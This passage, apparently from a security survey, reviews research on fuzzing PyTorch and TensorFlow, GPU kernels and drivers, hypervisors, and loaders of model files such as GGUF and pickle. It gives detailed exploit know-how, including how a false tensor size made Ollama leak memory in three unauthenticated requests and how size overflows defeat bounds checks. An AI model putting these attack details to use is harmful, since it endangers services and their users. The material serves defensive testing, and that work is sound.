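Qin and colleagues obtained working harnesses for 1,151 of the 1,576 PyTorch functions and 662 of the 1,452 TensorFlow functions they considered. Most failures were harnesses that didn't compile or link. They then compared FlashFuzz with ACETest, Pathfinder and TitanFuzz, giving each tool ten minutes per function. Each row of the table includes only the functions that both FlashFuzz and the other tool support, so FlashFuzz's figures vary between rows.

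| Library | Compared with | Validity rate, other tool | Validity rate, FlashFuzz | Unique crashes, other tool | Unique crashes, FlashFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | ACETest | 53% | 66% | 0 | 5 |
| PyTorch | Pathfinder | 62% | 63% | 0 | 5 |
| PyTorch | TitanFuzz | 61% | 66% | 1 | 17 |
| TensorFlow | ACETest | 39% | 95% | 3 | 21 |
| TensorFlow | Pathfinder | 18% | 95% | 5 | 16 |
| TensorFlow | TitanFuzz | 54% | 92% | 13 | 25 |

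The paper's summary reports coverage gains of up to 101% to 213%, but the detailed results are more mixed. On TensorFlow, FlashFuzz had only a marginal lead over TitanFuzz throughout, and over ACETest after three minutes. With about 111,000 inputs, TitanFuzz covered nearly as much of TensorFlow as FlashFuzz did with 59 million. FlashFuzz still found almost twice as many crashes there, probably because many crashes occur only when an unusual value reaches code that other inputs have already covered.

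Another experiment confirms that a higher validity rate can accompany weaker testing. When Qin and colleagues removed the tensor-building helpers from the model's instructions, the harnesses became simpler and PyTorch accepted more of their inputs. The validity rate on a sample of PyTorch functions rose from 65% to 77%, but the number of branches covered fell from 2,501 to 1,140, and the number of crashes fell from two to none.

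FlashFuzz ran for eight hours per function on newer versions of both libraries and found 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. Developers confirmed 41 and had fixed eight when the paper appeared. They rejected four other reports.

### Comparing two runs

FlashFuzz found 14 of the 42 bugs by comparing runs on a CPU and a GPU, a method called a differential oracle. The runs can differ in whether they crash as well as in their numerical results. For example, TensorFlow's function for adding a bias ran normally on the CPU but crashed on the GPU when given a 2 × 6 table and a particular layout setting. Finding bugs within GPU kernels requires additional tools.

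Small numerical differences are normal because computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can change the result. Near 100 million, for example, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. Subtracting 100 million afterwards gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and may add the terms in a different order from a CPU.

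Fuzzers therefore allow a tolerance. FUEL, a fuzzer that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *May the Feedback Be with You!*, describe, accepts two results *a* and *b* if

|*a* − *b*| ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 × |*b*|

For a result near 100, this allows a difference of about 0.1. Qin and colleagues set the relative part ten times higher, which would allow a difference of about 1. For very small results, the fixed part makes up nearly all of the tolerance, so if the correct value is 0.0001, an answer ten times too large passes. This matters for language models because most of the probabilities they assign to possible next tokens are tiny.

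Developers rejected five of FUEL's reports because the differences were too small, and Yang and colleagues raised the tolerance for later reports. A large difference isn't always a bug either. Naziri and colleagues reported a PyTorch function whose CPU and GPU results differed by about 1.07 billion. The developers said this was expected because the two versions use different linear algebra libraries, but Naziri and colleagues still don't regard the report as a false alarm. A third calculation in higher precision could help with such disputes by showing which answer is closer to the correct value, though some problems magnify rounding errors so much that neither answer is reliable.

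Random functions also cause false alarms if the two runs draw different numbers. More fundamentally, differential oracles miss any mistake that both versions share.

### Ordinary and compiled execution

PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the Python program reaches it, which is called eager mode. Its compiler, torch.compile, first records the operations as a graph, then merges or rearranges them and generates faster code. A fuzzer can check the compiled model's results against those from eager mode, since the two should match.

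Wrong results from PyTorch's compiler are common enough to worry its developers. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 296 bug reports that the developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. The compiler accounted for 138 of them, and 57 of those involved wrong results with no error message. A compiler bug of this kind stopped the language model OLMo from converging during training.

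FUEL looks for these bugs by generating small models that combine several operations, because some faults appear only when the compiler merges operations. One language model writes each test, and FUEL runs it in both modes. A second language model reads the outcome and suggests what to try next. If both modes raise an error, the test was probably invalid, and FUEL tries to repair it. If the outcomes differ, FUEL looks for similar bugs in related operations. For example, after finding a wrong result in a right bit shift, it tried the left shift and found a similar bug.

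In a 24-hour comparison on PyTorch, FUEL found eight bugs in 3,587 tests. NeuRI, which combines operations at random according to rules it has inferred, found two in 632,310 tests. NNSmith, which uses a solver to make every test valid, found one in 103,248 tests. These bug counts are small, but they suggest that well-chosen combinations of operations matter more than speed in compiler fuzzing. Overall, Yang and colleagues reported 104 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, of which developers confirmed 93 and fixed 53.

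One of the PyTorch bugs, which the paper identifies as CVE-2025-46148, involves a model that pads a block of numbers, flattens it, splits it in two and subtracts one half from the other. The compiler tried to merge the first three steps. During the indexing that followed, it assumed that a value was positive when it could also be zero. As a result, one number in the output was −2.3608 instead of −1.7754, without an error message. PyTorch's developers gave the bug their highest priority and fixed it.

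The public record for that CVE number describes a different bug from the one in the paper, so at least one of them is wrong about what the number refers to. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-46148* (2025), PyTorch up to version 2.6.0 gives incorrect results in eager mode for PairwiseDistance, which measures the distance between vectors. If the record describes a real bug, eager mode can be wrong, and a fuzzer that treats its output as correct would report the error as a compiler bug.

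Existing fuzzers still miss most of the bugs that make the compiler give wrong answers. Li and colleagues collected 116 such bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, and used a benchmark of them to test five fuzzers. Together, the fuzzers detected 33.8% of the bugs in the benchmark, but none of those that arise while the compiler builds its graph. One reason is that fuzzers usually compile and run each model only once. In one example, a model uses a counter to return the next number from a list each time it runs. Six runs should give 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, but the compiled version gave 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because it reused an old graph after the counter had changed.

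The largest group, 25 of the 116, involved operations that overwrite a tensor in place. When two variables share memory, a change to one should also appear in the other. In one case, the program replaced a tensor's values with their absolute values, but the compiled code failed to update the other tensor that shared its memory. Li and colleagues built AlignGuard, which uses a language model to add patterns like these to existing tests. It found 23 new bugs. Developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

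### Moving a known bug to a new function

Some silent bugs affect every version of a calculation, so comparing two versions doesn't reveal them. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces TransFuzz, which takes its oracles from old bug reports instead. A language model reads a report and its fix, then extracts the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the bug and the way to recognise it. TransFuzz then searches for functions that do similar work, and a model rewrites the test and its oracle for each one.

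For example, PyTorch has a function that reports whether an NVIDIA GPU supports the bf16 number format. According to an old bug report, it raised an error on machines without a GPU when it should have returned false. TransFuzz tested the equivalent function for Intel GPUs on a CPU-only machine and found that it also gave the wrong result. Comparing CPU and GPU outputs would not help here, but a test written for this function can check for the one correct value.

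The method assumes that similar functions have similar bugs. In a sample of 100 PyTorch bug reports, Zhang and colleagues found that bugs with more similar functions and triggers also tended to have more similar oracles (correlation 0.56). This is moderate support for the assumption, but the correlation may be slightly inflated because the same language model wrote all the descriptions being compared and may have repeated its own wording.

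Starting from 7,466 old PyTorch issues, TransFuzz found 31 new silent bugs in PyTorch. Of these, 23 had been there for more than three years, and CPU–GPU comparison would have missed 30. The 31 bugs include seven misleading messages, four wrong outputs and one wrong gradient, the quantity that training uses to adjust the weights. TransFuzz also found 48 crashes in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore. Zhang and colleagues did not try to transfer silent bugs between libraries, because the libraries differ too much in what counts as correct behaviour.

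Transferred oracles can be wrong. One old bug made multiplication give different results for *a* × *b* and *b* × *a* after compilation. TransFuzz applied the same test to the remainder function, where order should matter (7 divided by 3 leaves 1, but 3 divided by 7 leaves 3). Zhang and colleagues found that asking a language model whether an alarm from a transferred oracle was real didn't work. Only 31% of the alarms it accepted were real, compared with 28% of the whole sample. TransFuzz therefore records what happened during the test and has the model make several narrower checks. The model caught the remainder mistake when checking whether the oracle would raise an alarm even if the function had no bug. In a later check, it compares the new behaviour with developers' reasons for considering the original behaviour a bug.

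### Crashes that need absurd arguments

One objection to this work is that many of the crashes require arguments that no attacker controls. For example, one TensorFlow crash that FlashFuzz found needs a learning rate of about 5 × 10³⁶, while a normal value is well below 1. Anyone who can set the learning rate can usually edit the training program too, and so has easier ways to stop it.

The objection holds for crashes like that one. A library crash becomes a security flaw when someone can use it to do something they couldn't already do. Usually, a value from an outsider reaches the faulty function inside a program that other people depend on. For example, an inference service might take a number from a customer's request or run a model the customer uploaded.

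Ordinary arguments can trigger some of the bugs. PyTorch's combinations function lists the ways to choose a given number of items from a tensor. FlashFuzz gave it 11 numbers and asked for all combinations of length 10, with repeats allowed. There are 184,756 of these, but PyTorch first builds all 11¹⁰ (about 26 billion) ordered sequences, so the call uses up memory and hangs. If a web service passed a user's list and length directly to this function, one short request could take the service down. Other PyTorch users later reported similar problems with the function.

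The severity of a crash also depends on its type. When a library's own check stops the program, an attacker can cause an outage at most. A write outside a buffer is more serious because it can sometimes let an attacker run code. Of the 42 bugs that FlashFuzz found, eight were segmentation faults, in which a program accesses memory it isn't allowed to use, and one was a memory overflow. These nine deserve a closer look even if the arguments that trigger them seem unlikely.

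CVE numbers and severity scores aren't enough to determine whether a bug is a security risk. Bugs found by FUEL received 14 CVE numbers, including CVE-2025-55559, which scored 7.5 out of 10. In that bug, a TensorFlow model with a common padding setting runs normally in eager mode but raises an error when compiled. An attacker could use it to cause an outage only if a service compiled models with settings the attacker could choose. The 12 CVEs from TransFuzz scored 4.8 at most, although 11 of them were crashes. OSV's *CVE-2025-46148* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives a score of 5.3 to a bug that makes a function return wrong distances. The score counts this as a loss of confidentiality but not of integrity, which seems backwards.

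In these studies, the maintainers mostly treat the reports as correctness issues. They reject some because the documentation allows the behaviour or the numerical difference is acceptable. But they take wrong results seriously, and a core PyTorch developer told Yang and colleagues that silent errors are "always a high priority". PyTorch's maintainers fixed 53 of the 98 bugs that FUEL reported. TensorFlow's maintainers fixed none of the six bugs that FUEL reported and one of the 22 that FlashFuzz reported, so a company that relies on TensorFlow may have to work around a bug itself.

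A company that serves models can list the library functions that receive sizes, settings or values from customers, and fuzz those first, using inputs within the limits its service enforces. It can also add a limit wherever a small request leads to a very large calculation.

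## Fuzzing GPU programs, drivers and sandboxes

Comparing results from a CPU and a GPU can reveal a GPU kernel that computes the wrong answer, but it misses memory errors that leave the answer intact, such as a thread writing past the end of its output and corrupting another buffer. Finding those errors requires checks on the GPU itself, which ordinary fuzzers lack.

### Why ordinary fuzzers miss GPU errors

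Testing can easily miss a bug like the one in Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis's vector addition, where a faulty check lets one thread write just past the end of a list. The program assigns one thread to each position in the list. It launches threads in blocks of 256 and rounds up, so a list of 1,000 numbers gets four blocks, or 1,024 threads, numbered from 0. Threads 0 to 999 have work to do and the rest should do nothing, but the faulty check also lets thread 1,000 write. With 1,024 numbers, the last thread is number 1,023, so no thread writes past the end. A developer who tested only list lengths that are multiples of 256 would therefore never trigger the bug.

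Even when the overflow occurs, neither the GPU nor AddressSanitizer reports it, and CPU coverage gives the fuzzer little guidance. The GPU kernel has a separate branch for sums above one million, but the CPU does the same work for every valid input, checking the sizes, copying the lists and launching the GPU kernels. A fuzzer that measures only CPU coverage therefore records nothing new when an input reaches that branch, and discards the input. Even more of the work is hidden from the fuzzer in closed libraries such as nvTIFF, NVIDIA's library for TIFF images, where a single call launches at least four GPU kernels.

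### How NVIDIA's cuFuzz works

cuFuzz runs whole programs. Its harness is the program's own main function or, for a closed library, the sample program that NVIDIA supplies with it. The fuzzer mutates the input file, such as a JPEG image, and the program's CPU code checks and converts the file as usual before anything reaches the GPU.

cuFuzz measures coverage on the CPU with AFL++, a widely used fuzzing engine that adds the measurement code when it compiles the program. On the GPU, it uses binary instrumentation, which changes a program's machine code without needing its source. The tool NVBit replaces the first instruction of each basic block (a stretch of code without branches) with a jump to a short routine. The routine records the move from the previous block to this one, runs the displaced instruction, and returns. Thousands of threads may take the same branch at once, so only one thread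 in each group of 32 does the counting. cuFuzz then merges the GPU's record with the CPU's and keeps an input if either shows new coverage.

cuFuzz runs sanitizers in separate processes because NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer can't share a process with the GPU coverage tool. When an input takes a new path, cuFuzz runs it again under AddressSanitizer and three Compute Sanitizer tools. Memcheck finds accesses outside a buffer, initcheck finds reads of uninitialized memory, and racecheck finds data races, in which threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one writes to it.

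Starting CUDA again for every input is slow, so cuFuzz also has a persistent mode that tests up to 1,000 inputs in one process. The harness launches an empty GPU kernel before and after each input to mark when the coverage tool should reset its record and when it should collect it. In a 24-hour comparison, persistent mode reached more code in seven of 14 programs and the same amount in four. It didn't help the other three, two of which had to allocate large buffers again for every image.

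### What cuFuzz found and what it cost

cuFuzz found 43 new bugs in the 14 programs, 19 of them in commercial libraries, and maintainers have fixed 40. The remaining three are confirmed bugs in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network operations. Most of the other commercial bugs were in image decoders. Those matter to any service that decodes customers' pictures on a GPU, because the attacker supplies the file.

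The sanitizers contributed more than the GPU coverage did. Of the 43 bugs, 30 were in GPU code, and AFL++ on its own found none of those. With sanitizers but no GPU coverage, the fuzzer found 30 bugs in total, and adding GPU coverage raised this to 36. GPU coverage helped mainly with closed libraries, where the fuzzer reached 9% to 289% more GPU branches. For programs whose source code was available, plain AFL++ covered as much or more because it ran faster, so Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis recommend switching GPU coverage off when the whole program can be recompiled.

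Measuring GPU coverage and running sanitizers make fuzzing much slower. For inputs that reach the GPU, coverage measurement reduced throughput by 67%, and the sanitizers memcheck, racecheck and initcheck reduced it by 39%, 66% and 32% respectively. GPU fuzzing is slow to begin with, at tens of inputs per second at most, and one image program ran at only 1.2 inputs per second. Because of the slowdown, cuFuzz doesn't run the sanitizers on every input. When it did, it found only 28 bugs in the same 24 hours.

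Earlier GPU fuzzers called one GPU kernel at a time with invented arguments. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis built such harnesses for 22 kernels from the nine open-source programs in their study. The harnesses found 6 of 14 known GPU bugs and raised 16 false alarms. cuFuzz found all 14 and raised no false alarms, but its perfect score is partly circular because the list consists of bugs it had already found. Still, the harnesses found no real bugs outside the list.

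Testing a GPU kernel without the CPU code that launches it can miss bugs. For example, one image-resizing program doesn't check whether its requests for GPU memory succeed. If an image needs more memory than the GPU has, the request fails, but the program launches the kernel anyway, and the kernel reads from an invalid address. A harness for the kernel alone always allocates memory properly, so it never triggers this bug. Such a harness can also report false alarms, because it tests values that the CPU code never uses. One kernel always runs with a block size of 16, but the harness reported errors that occur only with other sizes.

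cuFuzz is weaker on data races. It found five, and all of them occurred every time the program ran the input. Its coverage record is the same whatever order the threads run in, so it has no means of steering towards a race that depends on precise timing.

### Translating GPU code for the CPU

*CuFuzz* (Singh, Na and colleagues, 2026) presents a Georgia Tech tool with almost the same name that doesn't use the GPU. It translates a CUDA program into a CPU program and fuzzes that with AFL++ and AddressSanitizer. Each block of GPU threads becomes one CPU thread, which runs the block's threads in a loop. Some GPU kernels contain barriers, where all the threads in a block must wait for each other. The translator splits the loop in two at each barrier, so every thread finishes the first part before any thread starts the second. GPU memory becomes ordinary CPU memory, which AddressSanitizer can check.

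Running thousands of threads in turn is slow, so CuFuzz skips most of them. In many GPU kernels, thread *i* of block *j* uses the memory position

*M* × *i* + *N* × *j* + *C*

where *M*, *N* and *C* are the same for every thread. A formula like this takes its highest and lowest values at the ends of the range, in the first or last thread of the first or last block. If any thread goes outside the buffer, at least one of those four does too, so CuFuzz needs to run only four threads.

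The proof assumes that every thread makes the access. If the GPU kernel contains a condition, such as "only if the position is below *n*", the last thread may skip the access while an earlier one goes out of bounds. For such kernels, CuFuzz runs whole blocks, starting at both ends and moving inwards, until it has covered every memory-access instruction. This would catch the faulty vector addition, because thread 1,000 is in the last block, but it can also stop too early. Suppose a kernel has 1,024 threads in four blocks, and the first 600 threads write to positions 0 to 599 of a buffer that has room for only 500 elements. The first block writes correctly, the last block writes nothing, and CuFuzz stops without running the two middle blocks, where the overflow happens.

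CuFuzz also deletes calculations that don't affect which memory the program uses. Skipping threads made programs 32 times faster on average, and deleting calculations added another 33%. But the translated program gives wrong numerical results, so it can't be used to check arithmetic.

Singh and colleagues report 122 vulnerabilities in 14 benchmark programs, but they count generously. Only 15 were crashes in GPU kernels. Another 67 were hangs, meaning runs longer than ten seconds, and 40 were crashes in CPU code. Some of the crashes came from a division by zero in CuFuzz's own runtime library. A set of 100 small tests with known memory errors provides better evidence for translation. AddressSanitizer detected 48 of the errors after translation, while Compute Sanitizer detected 36 on a real GPU. AddressSanitizer missed most of the rest because it places guard zones next to each buffer and can't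 detect an access that jumps over them.

### Solving for boundary values

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, concentrate on the parameters of deep learning functions. For an image convolution, the output height depends on the other settings:

*H*out = (*H*in + 2*P* − *D*(*K* − 1) − 1) / *S* + 1

Here *H*in is the input height, *P* the padding around the image, *K* the filter's height, *D* the spacing between the filter's elements and *S* the stride, the distance the filter moves at each step. An input height of 128 with *P* = 1, *D* = 1, *K* = 5 and *S* = 1 gives an output height of 126. GPU-Fuzz uses a solver to find values that satisfy such rules. Solvers tend to return the same few boundary values, so GPU-Fuzz keeps adding rules that exclude values it has already tried. It runs each combination of values on a GPU under Compute Sanitizer, using the deep learning libraries PyTorch,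 TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle.

GPU-Fuzz found 13 new bugs, five of which corrupted memory without any error message. Several involved integer overflow. In one case, PyTorch's ConvTranspose2d received an input with 40,000 rows and a stride of 200, which its interface allows, producing an output with about eight million rows. PyTorch counted the elements with a 64-bit integer and then copied the count into a 32-bit one, which can't hold a number above about 2.1 billion. The program therefore launched the wrong number of threads, and the GPU kernel wrote outside its buffer.

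In four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz triggered 26 memory errors on average, while NNSmith, which builds whole models, triggered none. The 26 must include repeats or known bugs, since the whole project found only 13 new bugs. The larger drawback is the labour of writing rules, which took two researchers about a month for 13 families of functions.

| | NVIDIA's cuFuzz | Georgia Tech's CuFuzz | GPU-Fuzz |
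|---|---|---|---|
| Closed libraries | Yes | No | Only through the deep learning library's calls |
| Accesses outside a buffer | Yes | Yes, unless they jump a guard zone | Yes |
| Reads of unfilled memory | Yes | No | None reported |
| Data races | Those that don't depend on timing | No | None reported |
| Wrong numerical results | No | No | No |

### Fuzzing with sequences of system calls

A flaw in a GPU program mostly endangers that program, but a flaw in the GPU driver endangers the whole machine. An attacker who compromises the driver gains full control of the operating-system kernel (Jung, Jang and colleagues, 2025, *Moneta*). Any program that can use the GPU, including one inside a customer's container, can send requests to the driver. Drivers are also large, and NVIDIA's has about 1.25 million lines of code, five times as many as AMD's.

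One way to test a driver is to give the GPU unusual programs to run. GraphicsFuzz did this with shaders, the small programs that draw graphics on a GPU. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), it found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver that its developers tried. Because web pages can contain shaders, remote attackers could exploit some of these bugs. One malicious page could capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone.

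The more common way is to fuzz system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating-system kernel. Google's syzkaller is the standard tool for this. Its inputs are sequences of calls, because most calls make sense only after others. Jung and colleagues give this example from a program that uses an NVIDIA GPU, shown here in simplified form:

```
a = open("/dev/nvidiactl")      # returns 48
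ioctl(a, ...)
b = open("/dev/nvidia0")        # returns 49
ioctl(b, REGISTER_FD, ...)
ioctl(a, MEMORY_ALLOC, ...)
```

Each call to `open` returns a number that later calls must use. The `ioctl` call takes a command code and data whose meaning depends on the driver. A fuzzer that sent random numbers would mostly get errors and never reach the code that allocates memory.

Syzkaller needs a description of each system call, with the types of its arguments, the allowed command codes, and which returned values other calls can use. It builds sequences of calls that fit the descriptions, runs them in a virtual machine, and keeps those that reach new kernel code. A kernel version of AddressSanitizer reports memory errors. *SyzParam* (2025) credits syzkaller with finding more than 7,500 vulnerabilities.

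People wrote most of the built-in descriptions by hand, which isn't practical for a million lines of driver code. SyzDescribe extracts descriptions by static analysis, and KernelGPT has a language model write them from the kernel's source. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security comparison of environments for running AI-written code, reports that KernelGPT found 24 previously unknown bugs in Linux but increased coverage by only 2.3% over syzkaller.

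Neither method works well on GPU drivers. *StepStone* (Zou, Pu et al., 2026) reports that SyzDescribe recovered no commands from AMD's driver, which keeps them in a lookup table instead of the usual chain of conditions. KernelGPT's descriptions of NVIDIA's driver referred to more than 60 missing data types and wouldn't compile.

### Recent results on GPU drivers

Zou and colleagues' fuzzer, StepStone, reaches the driver through the libraries that ordinary programs use, such as CUDA and the graphics library Vulkan. CUDA alone has more than 400 documented functions, and each one makes the necessary system calls itself. StepStone uses a language model to turn the documentation into syzkaller descriptions, one function at a time. A conventional parser supplies the data types because the model often got nested ones wrong.

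StepStone also uses the documentation to limit the values it tries for each argument. One CUDA function takes a 32-bit number as a flag, which allows about four billion values, but only two are valid. StepStone restricts flags to their valid values because drivers reject the others immediately, but it leaves sizes unrestricted because an invalid size may cause the kind of memory error the fuzzer is meant to find. In a 24-hour test with CUDA, fuzzing without the added flag values and links between functions covered slightly more than 15,000 basic blocks. Fuzzing with both reached that level in about an hour and ended at about 25,000.

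StepStone covered two to four times as much driver code as the descriptions from SyzDescribe, KernelGPT or Moneta, depending on the GPU. In week-long runs it found 11 new bugs, all in NVIDIA's driver. That driver is much larger than the others, and Zou and colleagues tested it on a server with eight GPUs but AMD's on a single consumer GPU, so the result doesn't show that NVIDIA's driver is worse.

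One of the bugs would threaten other customers on the same machine. A program can ask the driver to map GPU memory for direct use. In some cases the driver looked up the physical address in a record it had already freed. An attacker who filled the freed space with chosen data might be able to make the driver map any page of the machine's memory, including other customers' data. SyzDescribe couldn't have found this bug because it models only `open` and `ioctl`, and the flaw is in `mmap`.

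Using the libraries also means that StepStone is likely to miss bugs that only malformed requests trigger. A library checks its arguments and sends the driver well-formed requests, but an attacker can bypass the library and send requests that it never would.

Fuzzing is also hard because GPUs are scarce and some bugs appear only after a program has used the GPU for a while. Moneta, a fuzzer by Jung and colleagues, deals with both problems. It first runs a real workload, such as a 3D web page, in a virtual machine with a real GPU. At chosen moments it saves a snapshot of the virtual machine and records the system calls that follow. It then restores the snapshots on a server without a GPU and fuzzes from there, while software imitates the GPU's replies using rules from the recording. One 128-thread server ran 128 copies at once.

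On NVIDIA's driver, Moneta covered about 17,100 basic blocks in 24 hours, compared with about 7,600 without the snapshots. The gain was much smaller on AMD's driver, from about 3,600 to 3,900. Moneta found ten new bugs, five of them in NVIDIA's driver, three in AMD's and two in the driver for ARM's Mali GPUs. Four of the NVIDIA bugs appeared only with snapshots, including one from a snapshot taken after 9,441 system calls. To trigger that bug, a request must contain three valid identifiers that the driver issued earlier, which would be hard for a fuzzer to collect without a snapshot. Because imitating the GPU could produce false bugs, Jung and colleagues confirmed all ten on machines with real GPUs.

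StepStone had a large lead over Moneta, but Zou and colleagues used only Moneta's call descriptions and left out its snapshots. The two methods could be combined by running StepStone's calls from Moneta's snapshots.

### Containers and virtual machines

Sandboxes for untrusted code, such as programs written by a language model, often rely on containers or virtual machines. Code in an ordinary container makes system calls to the host's kernel, so fuzzing those calls also tests the container's isolation.

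System-call fuzzing doesn't test the container runtime, the software that sets up the container. For example, exploiting the NVIDIA toolkit flaw CVE-2025-23266 required neither a malformed system call nor a crash. A runtime fuzzer would need to take container images as inputs and mutate their settings, file links and paths. Its oracle would have to inspect the host after each start and report a failure if a root process had loaded a file from the container, or if the container had created a file outside its own storage.

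Each virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel, and a hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, separates it from the others on the host. *NecoFuzz* (Ishii, Fukai and Shinagawa, 2025) tests the part of the hypervisor that lets customers run virtual machines inside the ones they rent. Processors don't fully support this nested virtualization, so the hypervisor must emulate some processor features in software. A bug in this emulation could give one customer control of the host.

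Each input to NecoFuzz is a complete virtual machine. The processor's record of a virtual machine's state takes up several kilobytes, and many of its fields must be consistent with each other. A hypervisor rejects a random record at once, while a fully valid one doesn't test the hypervisor's checks. NecoFuzz therefore generates a random record, adjusts it until it is valid and then changes selected parts to make it slightly wrong. The rules for validity are long and partly undocumented, so NecoFuzz also loads records into a real processor and corrects its rules when the processor's behavior doesn't match them.

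NecoFuzz covered 84.7% of the nested virtualization code for Intel processors in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and 74.2% of the code for AMD. That was 1.4 times syzkaller's coverage on Intel and 11 times on AMD. It found six new vulnerabilities across KVM, Xen and VirtualBox. Developers confirmed all six and had fixed four when the paper appeared.

NecoFuzz leaves out virtual devices, including shared GPUs. NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager divides one GPU among several virtual machines. The security company ZeroPath describes a flaw in it, CVE-2025-23352, that could let a program with few privileges in one virtual machine run code on the host by making crafted GPU calls. A fuzzer could look for similar flaws using sequences of library calls like StepStone's, but it would also need a way to measure coverage in the manager on the host.

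## Fuzzing the loaders of model and dataset files

An attacker can compromise a machine without sending it any requests if someone there downloads and opens a malicious file. Engineers routinely download models and datasets that strangers upload to sites such as Hugging Face. The loader, the program that opens such a file, often has access to credentials, customers' data and a GPU. Datasets deserve the same suspicion as models, since a malicious one played a part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

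### Formats that run code and formats that hold data

Pickle, the Python format behind the ShadowMQ flaws in messages between servers, is also a common format for model files. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) notes that files ending in .bin, .pt and .pth typically use it. Loading a pickled file or message runs any function it names. In a model file, that function normally creates a tensor, but it could also run a shell command.

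Other formats are meant to hold only data. The danger then comes from a flaw in the parser (the code that reads the file's structure) or from an optional feature that does more than store numbers.

| Format | Contents | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Loading the file runs functions it names |
| safetensors | A text header and the weights | Parser flaws |
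| GGUF | Metadata, weights, often a chat template | Parser flaws, the template |
| ONNX | A graph of operations and its weights | Parser flaws, paths to separate weight files |
| HDF5 | Nested arrays with labels | Parser flaws, Python code that Keras stores inside |

Keras, a library for building neural networks, can save models in HDF5, and its Lambda layers can contain arbitrary Python code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites a vulnerability in these layers as evidence that the problem extends beyond pickle to any format that mixes data with executable logic. GGUF's optional feature, the chat template, is milder. It is a short program in the Jinja language that arranges a conversation into the text a model expects. Red Hat Bugzilla (2026) records a bug in which a seven-character template causes an internal check to fail in llama.cpp,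 a popular inference engine written in C and C++.

### How a false size leaks memory

Both llama.cpp and Ollama load models from GGUF files. The table follows the layout in *gguf.h*, part of the ggml library that llama.cpp is built on, and adds an example of a malicious file with one tensor.

| Part | Field | Bytes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | The letters GGUF | 4 | GGUF |
| | Version | 4 | 3 |
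| | Number of tensors | 8 | 1 |
| | Number of metadata entries | 8 | 2 |
| Metadata, for each entry | Key, type and value | Varies | Model's name |
| Tensor information, for each tensor | Name | 8 for its length, then the text | "weights" |
| | Number of dimensions | 4 | 1 |
| | Size along each dimension | 8 each | 1,000,000 |
| | Data type | 4 | F16, two bytes per number |
| | Offset, where its data starts | 8 | 0 |
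| Padding | Zeros | Varies | |
| Tensor data | The weights | Varies | 2,000 bytes, then the file ends |

The tensor information declares a million two-byte numbers, or 2,000,000 bytes, but the file contains only 2,000 bytes. A program that uses the declared size without checking it will read those 2,000 bytes and then the next 1,998,000 bytes in memory.

Until version 0.17.1, Ollama could read past the end of a tensor's data, a flaw now known as CVE-2026-7482. Cyera, the security company that found the bug, traces it in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) to quantization, the conversion of weights to another number format. Ollama multiplied the tensor's declared dimensions to get the number of elements, then converted that many without checking how much data the tensor had. Ollama is mostly written in Go, which normally stops a program when it reads outside a buffer, but the conversion code used Go's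 "unsafe" package, which bypasses that protection.

The extra memory ended up in the new model file. Most conversions lose precision and would have garbled it, but converting two-byte numbers to four-byte numbers loses nothing. An attacker could therefore request that conversion and recover the original bytes. Ollama would then upload the model to the attacker's server, because it accepted a web address as a model's name. The attack took three requests, none of which required a login.

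According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the leaked memory could include API keys, other environment variables, system prompts and other users' conversations. Cyera put the number of Ollama servers exposed to the internet at about 300,000, though some may already have been running the fixed version. Cyera states that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default, but the CVE record says that it accepts them only from the same machine until the operator changes a setting, as many do. CISA's assessment in the record, dated 4 May 2026, lists no exploitation.

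The fix checks that each tensor's offset and size fit inside the file, and rechecks the length before the conversion. Ollama shared the fix with Cyera on 25 February, but the CVE entry didn't appear until May. Cyera had warned that without a clear security notice, users wouldn't know the update was urgent.

The official safetensors reader already makes a check of this kind. It calculates where the last tensor should end and rejects the file if it doesn't end exactly there. This doesn't protect people who use a different reader. *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* demonstrates an out-of-bounds read in the newer of a third-party reader's two interfaces. The project's fuzzer tested only the older interface.

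### Sizes that wrap around

A size check can be wrong because computers store sizes in a fixed number of bits. Suppose a file declares a tensor of 2⁶² + 16 elements of four bytes each. The tensor would need 2⁶⁴ + 64 bytes, which doesn't fit in a 64-bit number, so the result wraps around to 64. If the file contains 64 bytes of data, the check passes.

llama.cpp has had several flaws of this type. In OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), crafted tensor dimensions overflow the size calculation and get past the memory check. Developers fixed another overflow in the GGUF parser in July 2025, but they overlooked some parts of the code. OSV's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes the result, in which llama.cpp allocates too small a buffer and then writes at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past its end. This is potentially worse than Ollama's leak, which only read outside a buffer.

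Adding the offset to the size can overflow too. A safer check first confirms that the offset is no greater than the length of the data, then that the size is no greater than the length minus the offset. The subtraction can't wrap around because the first step rules out a negative result.

### Structure-aware fuzzing

An ordinary fuzzer changes bytes without regard to the format, so most of its files fail early in loading. If it changes one of the letters in "GGUF", the loader stops at once. If it changes the stored length of a tensor's name, the loader reads every later field from the wrong position.

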